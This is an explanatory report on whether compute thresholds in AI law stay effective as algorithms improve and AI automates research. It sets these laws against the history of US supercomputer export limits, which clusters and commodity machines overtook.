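# Compute thresholds and automated AI research: whether limits on computing power keep their force

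## What compute thresholds are and where they stand in 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a legal duty, a licence requirement or a ban applies. From the 1980s the United States required a licence to export computers above a set performance, and officials had to raise the limit repeatedly because ordinary machines kept exceeding it. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales to China of the chips used to train AI systems. A year later President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to tell the government about any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union, California and New York have since put similar thresholds into law.

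Legislators chose computation because a developer can estimate it fairly well before training, when nobody yet knows how dangerous the model will be. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that computation takes little effort to measure, that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it, and that it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts small companies. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look.

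The relation between compute and capability keeps changing because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, and AI systems increasingly do the research that finds those algorithms. A threshold that identified the most dangerous models in one year may identify the wrong ones three years later, and thresholds may become outdated faster over time.

### Compute, training and efficiency

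Compute means the computing work used to train and run AI systems, or the hardware that does the work. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. These totals are so large that laws give them as powers of ten. The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and it is ten times as large as 10^25.

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or computer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares total compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to the reading on its speedometer. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than half a million A100-weeks.

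A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Pre-training, one long run on a huge body of text and other data, has traditionally taken most of the computation. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and trains it further to strengthen whatever scored well. Inference is running the finished model, and a limit on training compute doesn't cover it. A single request takes very little compute, but a popular model answers so many that its inference can, over time, use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training did.

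Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. The least compute needed to reach a given capability is the required level, which falls as algorithmic efficiency rises. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI, from having ideas and writing code to running experiments and analysing results. It matters for compute thresholds partly because it may raise algorithmic efficiency faster than human researchers would. It also uses a great deal of compute on inference and many modest experiments, none of which need come near the size of run that a law covers.

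### Chips, clusters and training runs

Governments can draw a line at three different places, and each serves a different purpose.

A chip limit caps the performance of a single chip or machine that a company may export without a licence. Its purpose is to keep more powerful hardware from buyers, whatever they intend to do with it. The US rules on AI chips work this way, using a performance formula that officials have revised since 2022. The obvious way around the limit is to buy many weaker machines and link them, which is called clustering.

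Limits or reporting duties on clusters or chip stocks (all the AI chips that a developer or country can use) let a government see who could train a large model before anyone does. The 2023 executive order required anyone who owned a cluster in one data centre with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, and fast enough connections between its machines, to report it.

A training-run threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train one model. It determines which models, and therefore which developers, are subject to duties such as safety testing and incident reporting, but it does not limit how much compute anyone can use.

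Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would take about 29,000 chips, if each performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. That is roughly 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Chips in a big cluster run well below top speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At the assumed speed, each chip performs about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,900 chips for a hundred days, or 29,000 for ten.

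A cluster of 29,000 H100s is large, expensive and visible, though far from the largest, but its owner would not have had to report it under the 2023 order's cluster rule. At about 10^15 FLOP/s each, the chips have a combined top speed of 2.9×10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the reporting threshold. The owner could have used them to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days, and only the separate duty to report training runs would have applied. A threshold in total FLOP covers developers who train for longer on smaller clusters, whom a threshold in FLOP/s misses.

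### The legal lines in December 2026

Only two training-run thresholds are actually in force, one in the EU and one in California. New York's takes effect within weeks.

| Measure | Line | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
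| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from developers with revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, test results, security of model weights | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
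| US AI Diffusion rule (2025) | 10^26 operations | Export licence for the weights of unpublished models | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | 10^26 operations | Federal oversight of frontier developers | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not enacted |

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the EU AI Act as it read on 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them once its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. This is the main way models become subject to the heavier duties, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

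California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A model below that threshold falls outside the law however capable it is, although the state encourages developers to report safety incidents with such models anyway. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have the heavier duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly sending the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

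New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that identified large developers by their compute. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that they replaced the compute test with California's revenue test. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers, but it uses revenue to determine which developers bear most of the obligations. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

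Illinois followed with a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its drafters borrowed heavily from the California and New York acts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and added a yearly independent audit for large developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states together have created a national standard in practice, because developers will not build a separate product for each state.

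These laws count compute somewhat differently. California and New York add the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. A recital in the EU Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training, because the measured relation between compute and performance concerns pre-training, fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute, and downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times. The second reason is weaker now that developers have begun to use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, and a count that left it out would miss a good part of what makes a model capable.

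The US federal government has backed away from compute thresholds but may be returning to them. The 2023 order set the 10^26 line, with a lower one of 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models above 10^26. It would also have capped the chip performance that most countries could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it.

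In June 2026 a bipartisan House group led by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft AI bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The draft came days after President Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Mollenkamp, CQ Roll Call). The group's FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The bill is pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

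The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25 despite two years of complaints. France and Germany pressed for a higher number to spare their own companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, through a delegated act, and in February 2026 a review was among its priorities for the year. By April it had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The EU then amended other parts of the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, and the text of 27 July leaves the threshold unchanged. The pressure on the Commission has been to raise the number, although rising algorithmic efficiency is, if anything, a reason to lower it.

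### What makes a threshold meaningful

A threshold can be in force and accomplish very little. Three questions separate the ones that matter from the ones that merely exist.

A compute threshold can fail by missing dangerous models or by including harmless ones. The European Commission describes the 10^25 figure as a way to capture the most advanced models, which it says come from "a handful of companies". If tens of models pass the threshold, it no longer singles out the most advanced. Whether this is a failure depends on what those models can do. A frontier model that was dangerous in 2023 does not become less dangerous because newer models have overtaken it, though people may have since learned to defend against it.

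To enforce a threshold, someone other than the developer must be able to detect that a run crossed it and then act. Higher thresholds are easier to enforce, because 29,000 chips are much harder to hide than 2,900. Enforcement also depends on staff. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. For now, the laws rely mostly on developers to count their own compute.

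If developers can reach the same capability with less compute, a compute threshold covers only those who use a lot of it. California's legislators anticipated this in their findings for SB 53, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

How much this last question matters depends on what the control is for. If the answer is no, a disclosure duty can still work for quite a while, because the leading developers want the best model they can get and will exceed the threshold anyway. An export ban would not stay effective for that long, because it is meant to keep a capability from someone who will look for every way to reach it with less compute.

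## A test of whether a threshold can still work

An export ban stops working once the people it targets can get enough computing power anyway. In 1995 the US Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study of how to tell when that has happened. At the time, American firms needed special permission to export any computer above 1,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a rating that officials calculated from a machine's hardware alone. Makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, had complained that the rules treated them as supercomputer companies. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had about three months to complete the study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), which gave the government a choice of new limits and a test that any limit on computing power has to pass.

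### Three premises

The test starts from three premises on which the export policy rested:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computing. Without it, nobody can solve them, or only in a much poorer form.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
3. The machines have features that let a government control who gets them.

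If either of the first two is false, there is no reason to have the control. A country gains little from designing a fighter aircraft on a supercomputer if it has no factory that could build one. If the third is false, the control might be worth having, but nobody can enforce it.

Goodman and colleagues thought that all three had held during the Cold War. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, explains that control was possible then because early supercomputers were large, manufacturers made few of them, and buyers depended on long-term vendor support. That made it hard to acquire one secretly or to use it afterwards. From the late 1980s, buyers had other ways to get similar performance.

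Each premise can fail. There may be no problems left that need a controlled machine, because ordinary computers have become powerful enough for all the old problems and no harder ones have replaced them. The authors pointed out that cost alone could cause this. If military engineers find that a collection of cheaper machines is better value than the most powerful one, they will work on problems that the cheaper machines can handle.

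The countries with the necessary know-how might also stop being a concern, though the authors left that question to others. Or the fastest machine on the market might become no faster than the fastest one that cannot be controlled. The authors thought this could happen if the industry stopped building powerful single machines from proprietary parts and instead sold uncontrollable building blocks for customers to combine.

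### The two bounds

The premises imply that a workable limit must lie between two levels of computing power. The lower one is the uncontrollable level, which a buyer can get regardless of export rules. A limit below it burdens a government's own exporters without stopping any buyer. The upper one is the required level, which is the computing power needed for the problem that worries the government. A limit above it lets a buyer get a good enough machine without a licence. Once the uncontrollable level passes the required level, no limit works for that problem.

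To find the uncontrollable level, Goodman and colleagues compared the best machines that Russia, China and India had built for themselves with the best Western machines that nobody could keep track of. The Western machines were ahead. The authors judged which machines nobody could track by considering each machine's size and price, how many units were in use, whether the maker sold through dealers, how soon old units reached the second-hand market, and how easily a customer could upgrade it.

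Upgrades were a particular problem. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold one of its machines with two processors for $128,000 and with 18 processors for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with a small machine below the export limit and add processors later without the manufacturer knowing.

The authors judged that a machine of this kind becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. By that rule, the uncontrollable level was about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 and would rise to about 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. The rule made short forecasts fairly safe, because the machines that would set the 1997 level were already coming onto the market. But the rule was a guess, and the authors wrote that if machines became uncontrollable after only one year, limits of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would already be going out of date in 1996.

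They thought most clusters of workstations were impossible to control, but left clusters out of this calculation because the networks of the time were too slow for problems whose parts constantly exchange data. In one test they cite, 16 workstations with a combined rating of about 640 MTOPS ran a weather model four times slower than a single Cray supercomputer processor rated at 500 MTOPS.

To find the required level, the authors reviewed data on about 700 Defense Department applications and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked each person to name the least powerful computer on which they could still do the work, then looked up its rating. The question was unusual for engineers, who tend to consider whatever computer they have barely adequate, and the authors warned that the answers could be rather subjective.

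Many of the applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export rules could no longer affect them. The same was true of essentially all the basic work on nuclear weapons and codes, which had been the main justification for the policy. Above the uncontrollable level, one group of applications started at roughly 7,000 MTOPS and included the development of acoustic sensors and the processing of radar images. A second group started at about 10,000 MTOPS and consisted largely of military operations. The computing power needed also depended heavily on the details of the problem. A 200-MTOPS workstation could run a typical global weather model at a resolution of 120 kilometres, but a military forecast at 45 kilometres needed more than 10,000 MTOPS.

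So in 1995 a limit between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS passed the test. The authors saw little reason to go higher yet, because that would give up the group at 7,000 for a small economic gain.

### How long the gap stays open

The uncontrollable level rises every year and the required level for a given problem tends to fall, so a limit that passes the test today will eventually fail it. If both levels change at steady rates, it is easy to calculate the closing time, which is the number of years until they meet.

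Let U be the uncontrollable level today and R the required level. If U grows at a yearly log rate g (the natural logarithm of the factor by which it grows in a year), it will be U × e^(gt) after t years. If R shrinks at a yearly log rate a, it will be R × e^(−at). Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

closing time = ln(R ÷ U) ÷ (g + a)

In the 1995 figures, U rises from 4,200 to 7,600 MTOPS in two years, so g is ln(7,600 ÷ 4,200) ÷ 2, or about 0.30, which is roughly 35 percent growth a year. The figures hold the requirements fixed, so a is zero. For the problems that need 7,000 MTOPS, ln(7,000 ÷ 4,200) is 0.51, and dividing by 0.30 gives a closing time of 1.7 years, which is early 1997. For those that need 10,000, it is 0.87 ÷ 0.30, or 2.9 years, which is the spring of 1998. Real progress was less steady, with U rising 14 percent in the first year and 58 percent in the second in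 the study's figures. The average rate brings U to 16,000 MTOPS at the end of 1999, and the authors expected it to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Because the closing time depends on the logarithm of the requirement, at this rate a problem that needs twice as much computing power stays out of reach for only 2.3 years longer. The two rates add, so better methods shorten the closing time just as faster machines do. If new methods had cut the requirement of the 10,000-MTOPS problems by a fifth every year, the closing time would have been 1.7 years instead of 2.9.

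Goodman and colleagues expected requirements to fall, because the same result takes fewer operations and less memory as algorithms, models and system software improve. They wrote that a breakthrough in algorithms can cut a requirement sharply. They also acknowledged that their figures, which came from American engineers with good machines, might be too high for other countries, because scientists with poor hardware sometimes make up for it with better methods.

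They also observed that new demanding problems keep appearing, which helps keep the control useful. An engineer who gets a faster computer makes the simulation finer or tries something that nobody could do before. The authors therefore warned against assuming that demanding problems would one day run out, and recalled early predictions that the world would need fewer than a dozen computers like ENIAC, the American machine of the 1940s. A government can keep a limit useful by raising it as the level of computing power it cannot control rises, but each time it gives up control over the problems that now fall below the limit.

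### Doubts about the study

In January 1996 the government raised the limit to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, and to 2,000 for military buyers. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later criticized the study behind the decision. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the study had no empirical evidence that machines at these levels were uncontrollable, did not calculate what control would cost, and used vague criteria. For example, it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

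GAO also objected that the study covered only American military uses, although the government had asked the authors to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines. The lead author replied that the government did not have the data. This serious gap left the second premise largely untested. But the government had not followed the study closely. Its limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was well below the level that the authors considered uncontrollable, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it.

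William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the study before a Senate subcommittee on the day GAO published its report. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), he tells senators to look for the evidence in the market, where firms had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above that. He did not think the United States could keep well-funded weapons organisations from secretly obtaining machines much below 10,000 MTOPS. That limit is close to the roughly 11,000 MTOPS that the 1995 growth rate gives for that month.

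But Reinsch was defending his own department's decision, and sales figures do not show whether a weapons laboratory could obtain a machine. GAO asked the agencies for cases in which a country of concern had upgraded an exported computer beyond the limit, and they had none. However, 17 American computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration announced in 1998 that the study's forecast had proved correct, but it was referring to the wide availability of machines above 2,000 MTOPS. The study's forecast for 1997 was 7,600 MTOPS, a much bolder claim.

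Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They concluded that export controls were still viable but much weaker than in the past. They found plenty of problems of national security interest, but it had become difficult to find any that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and on which its work would suffer severely without computers the United States could still control. The study provided much of the basis for the government's further changes in 1999. By January 2002, according to GAO, the President was raising the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia to 190,000 MTOPS.

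### Applying the test to AI

The two bounds apply to AI with little change. A limit on compute can keep a dangerous capability from someone only if the capability needs more compute than that person can get despite the limit. The formula also carries over, with levels measured in total FLOP instead of MTOPS, but the fall in the required level can no longer be set to zero. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, the required level falls at a yearly log rate of about 0.9. That is three times the rate at which the uncontrollable level rose in the 1995 figures, before counting any improvement in chips.

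The required level is harder to find for AI. Goodman and colleagues could ask an engineer which computer a known program needed, but an AI developer learns what a model can do by training it. Nobody knows whether less compute would have been enough until somebody succeeds with less. The compute used to train the first model with a dangerous capability therefore overestimates the required level, perhaps by a lot. Developers who cannot buy the best chips have the strongest reason to find ways to train such a model with less.

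Deadlines also matter less for AI training than they did for many of the most demanding computing problems of the 1990s. A forecast that arrives after the battle is useless, and a radar has to process its data as they come in. A training run has no such deadline, so a developer with fewer chips can train for longer. A limit on chips therefore often delays a capability that a limit on supercomputers would have denied. The delay may still be very valuable if the side imposing the limit uses it to get further ahead or to prepare defences.

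The 1995 argument for ignoring clusters does not apply to AI, since developers train all large models on clusters. The uncontrollable level for AI depends on how fast each chip is and on how many chips a buyer can collect and connect without the government stopping it. The level therefore depends partly on the buyer's money and ability to avoid detection, and it can differ greatly between a small company and a state.

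Automated AI research weakens another barrier, the shortage of people who know how to use the hardware. In the 1990s a country needed its own experienced scientists to make good use of a supercomputer. If AI systems can do much of the research, a group with enough chips and a capable model needs fewer experts, so more groups will satisfy the second premise.

New capabilities keep appearing at the frontier, as new problems did for supercomputers, so a threshold that rises with the frontier will always cover something. But the older models that fall below it stay as dangerous as they were.

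The biggest difference is that a trained model, unlike a supercomputer, can be copied. Anyone who gets the model file, whether the developer published it or someone stole it, can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model. The required compute therefore drops in a single step from the amount used for the whole training run to the far smaller amount needed to use the result. The formula assumes a gradual decline and doesn't account for this drop, so its closing time for AI is the longest that a limit could last, even if both rates are right.

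For AI, the test therefore needs a fourth premise, that trained models stay with the developers who trained them. Limits on chips cannot guarantee this, which is presumably why the AI Diffusion rule also covered the weights of closed models. The rule left out models whose developers had already published the weights, since controls could no longer contain them.

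## How commodity computers and clusters overtook the supercomputer limits

In January 1996 a civilian buyer in China or Russia could import an American computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. By March 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS. Officials kept raising it because mass-market processors, and the ordinary servers built from them, were catching up with it. Over the same years universities and laboratories learned to link cheap computers into clusters whose performance far exceeded even the raised limits. Raising the limit accounted for faster processors but left more machines uncontrolled. It did not address clusters, because the rules applied to each machine separately.

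### What MTOPS measured

The Commerce Department used MTOPS from 1991 until April 2006, when it switched to a new formula, explained in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (US Department of Commerce, 2006). The rating's formal name was composite theoretical performance. It was "theoretical" because it gave the number of operations a computer could carry out each second if its processors never had to wait for data, and "composite" because it combined the performance of all the machine's processors into one number.

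Supporters of MTOPS liked having a common scale for every type of computer and thought an imperfect measure was better than none, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a 2006 briefing for Congress by its researchers McLoughlin and Fergusson.

In practice, a chip's rating depended mostly on its clock rate, the number of cycles it completes per second. In figures that GAO collected from manufacturers in 1999, versions of Intel's Pentium III had ratings of 1,283 MTOPS at 550 megahertz, 1,710 at 733 and 1,750 at 750, which is 2.33 MTOPS per megahertz each time. Motorola's G4, whose different design did more in each cycle, had 6.17 MTOPS per megahertz at every speed.

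The MTOPS rating left out much of what determines how fast a program runs, including the time a processor spends waiting for numbers to arrive from memory and the speed of the connections between processors. A well-tuned program on a Cray supercomputer, which had very fast memory, might reach 80 to 90 percent of the machine's theoretical speed, while programs on computers that combined many ordinary processors typically reached 10 to 20 percent. GAO noted in 1998 that a higher MTOPS figure meant greater raw performance in principle, but not better performance on any particular job.

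In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, manufacturers and academics to consider whether MTOPS was still a good enough measure. They found that a machine's actual performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They thought this was tolerable for a single computing element but expected the differences to grow. By 2000 the government and industry experts GAO consulted agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure, even for single machines.

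The rating also overstated the performance of machines with several processors. One 750-megahertz Pentium III Xeon was rated at 1,750 MTOPS, and each additional processor in the same machine added 1,500, so eight of them came to about 12,250. Real programs rarely gain that much from an eighth processor, because all eight share one memory. The rating was even less meaningful for a cluster of separate computers, because multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging intermediate results.

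### Four tiers of countries and a rising limit

Under the 1996 rules, officials sorted countries into four tiers based on their compliance with nonproliferation agreements, their relations with the United States, and the risk that computers sent there would be diverted to someone else.

Tier 1, mostly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America and Africa, much of Asia and parts of Central Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers above 2,000. The government banned almost all computer exports to the seven Tier 4 countries, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

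The table follows tier 3 from 1996 onwards. The two earlier limits applied more widely, because the tiers did not yet exist.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Buyers who needed a licence above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Most foreign buyers |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Most foreign buyers |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military buyers in tier 3 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
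| January 2000 | 6,500 | Military buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

For civilian buyers in tier 3, the limit rose from 7,000 to 190,000 in about six years, which is 27-fold, or a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. The limit for military buyers started at 2,000, so it rose by a factor of about 2.1 a year. The top and bottom rows of the table differ almost a thousandfold over ten years, but they cover different groups of buyers, so that ratio doesn't show how much the limit rose for any one group.

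The limit also rose very unevenly. The civilian limit did not change from January 1996 to July 1999, and the first increase less than doubled it. Over the next two and a half years it rose more than fifteenfold. The White House announced the step to 85,000 on 10 January 2001, and the regulations followed on 19 January, President Clinton's last full day in office, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of an official report. The reason given in the Federal Register (2002) rule that set the limit at 190,000 was the widespread availability of such computers.

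This was much faster than the 1995 forecast in *Building on the Basics*. The paper placed a workable limit between the uncontrollable level and the required level, and projected that the uncontrollable level would rise by about 35 percent a year. At that rate, a limit of 7,000 in January 1996 would have reached about 43,000 by March 2002, less than a quarter of the actual figure.

### Faster processors and bigger ordinary machines

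Part of the explanation is how officials chose each new limit. They asked the industry which mass-market machines would be on sale within about six months, then set the limit just above them. In July 1999 those machines were servers with four or eight Intel processors. A server with eight of the processors due in mid-2000 would be rated at 12,251 MTOPS, and the civilian limit became 12,300. A server with four would be rated at 6,250, and the military limit became 6,500. A year later the industry expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001, and the limit became 28,000.

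The 2002 increase followed Intel's Itanium chip, rated at about 6,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a popular server with 32 of these chips was rated at 190,000.

The limit rose from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS, a factor of 15.4. In the machines officials used as their reference, the rating per processor rose from about 1,530 to about 5,940 MTOPS, a factor of 3.9. The remaining factor of 4 came from the number of processors in a machine that officials considered ordinary, which rose from eight to 32. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore account for only about half of the increase, and the rest reflects a judgement about which machines the government could still control.

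The separate limit for military buyers was based on the idea that four-processor machines were easier to buy or assemble than eight-processor ones. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), the Commerce office in charge of the controls, dropped the separate limit. Processors, circuit boards and operating systems had improved and were available worldwide, so the agencies no longer saw a difference in how easy the two kinds of machine were to get.

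Meanwhile, single chips passed the older limits. In 1999 AMD's Athlon and Motorola's G4, both processors for personal computers, were rated at 2,130 and 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit for a whole computer exported to a military buyer in tier 3. The fastest mass-market chips reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS by August 2000. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

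An office computer in 2004 was therefore about as powerful, by this measure, as the strongest machine a Chinese company could import without a licence in 1996. Its rating was 30 to 60 times the threshold that defined a supercomputer in 1992. The engineers who designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, used a Cray with a rating of 958.

Foreign competition had little to do with this. In 1998 GAO found that American companies dominated the market and had lost no sales in tier 3 countries to foreign suppliers. Japanese companies were the only global competitors, and two of the three told GAO they sold nothing to tier 3. China, India and Russia made only a few machines, mostly with American processors. China announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but US officials could not confirm the figure.

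American suppliers thus had a near-monopoly, but this did not help the government because the processors and other parts were on general sale and export rules mostly did not restrict them. A buyer who could not import a particular server could import the parts and build it. In January 2003 the government went further and stopped requiring licences to export general-purpose processors to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

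GAO thought that officials were too quick to declare machines uncontrollable. They declared eight-processor servers uncontrollable in July 1999, when these had only just gone on sale. The Defense Department said that manufacturers would produce four- and eight-processor systems in the millions, but an industry forecast used by the government predicted sales of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines in 2000. Most would go to the United States and its close allies. Officials also claimed that buyers could upgrade machines themselves, but three of the largest sellers told GAO that customers who wanted to add a Pentium III had to return to the company. Neither the law nor the government had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so nobody could check the officials' judgement. In August 2002 GAO also called for a more thorough analysis of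 the increase to 190,000.

These criticisms are persuasive for 1999. A lower limit would probably have kept eight-processor servers from some buyers for a while. But it could not have worked for long, because within five years desktop computers had reached about the same rating.

### Clusters

A cluster starts with ordinary computers, each with its own processor and memory. The builder puts a network card in each one, connects them by cable to a switch, and installs software that lets programs on different machines send each other messages. The programmer then divides the problem among the computers. In a weather model, for instance, each computer can take one patch of the map and calculate what happens there over the next few minutes. It then sends the values along the edges of its patch to the computers working on the neighbouring patches, receives theirs, and calculates the few minutes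 after that. The more the pieces depend on one another, the more time the computers spend waiting for the network.

The 1995 study left clusters out of its limits because networks were too slow, but this changed within about three years. In April 1998 staff at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, built a cluster called Avalon in four days from 70 commercial processors. It cost $150,000 and was rated at about 37,900 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for a single machine that a civilian in China could import without a licence.

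In May 1999 a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. When the committee reported, the civilian limit for tier 3 was 7,000 MTOPS, a tenth of the cluster figure. The limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, which was 40 percent of the cluster figure.

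GAO's December 2000 report included photographs of two such clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. The Indian cluster shows that a tier 3 institution could build one, but GAO gave no rating for it, so the report doesn't show how powerful it was. Another Indian facility advertised a new design that used clusters of workstations and commercial network links. That facility was on the US government's list of foreign buyers who might divert technology to weapons of mass destruction.

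The evidence about China comes from a House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox. The House set it up in 1998 in response to allegations that two American satellite companies had passed technology to China, but the committee also investigated computers. In the public version of its report, released in May 1999, it found that Chinese users were clustering lower-end American machines to get more computing power. It also found that exporters could not tell which buyers were civilian because the line between private and state companies in China was too blurred, and that China's resistance to inspections kept American officials from checking where the computers were and how they were used. The committee recommended a law requiring tests, before export, of computers that buyers might cluster, and two months after the report's release the administration raised the limit.

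McLoughlin and Fergusson call the Cox report controversial, but its finding on clusters fits the export figures. According to GAO, the US government approved the export to China of 1,924 computers above 2,000 MTOPS between November 1997 and August 1999, with an average rating of about 3,600. Their combined rating was about 6.9 million MTOPS, or a thousand times the limit for one machine. Exporters may not have shipped them all, and they were for many different buyers, so nobody could have joined them into one cluster. But 20 of them would have matched the 70,000-MTOPS clusters on paper. Government agencies could object to individual sales but rarely did. Of the 4,092 computers approved for all tier 3 countries in this period, only 141 required a licence because the buyer or use might be sensitive.

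### How good the clusters were

A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS was less useful than a single machine with the same rating. Livermore's analysts estimated that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that ratio applies to the largest clusters, they matched a machine of about 23,000 MTOPS, slightly below the August 2000 limit. But networking added only 10 to 30 percent to the price of the computers, so a buyer could make up for much of the loss by adding more computers, as long as the problem divided well.

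Running a cluster was harder than building one. Los Alamos officials told GAO that people in countries such as China and India knew how to build clusters, and that the laboratory's staff were in contact with some of them. But a computer centre also has to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data between disks, networks and archives. American users paid manufacturers for software that did this, while owners of home-made clusters had to do it by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap.

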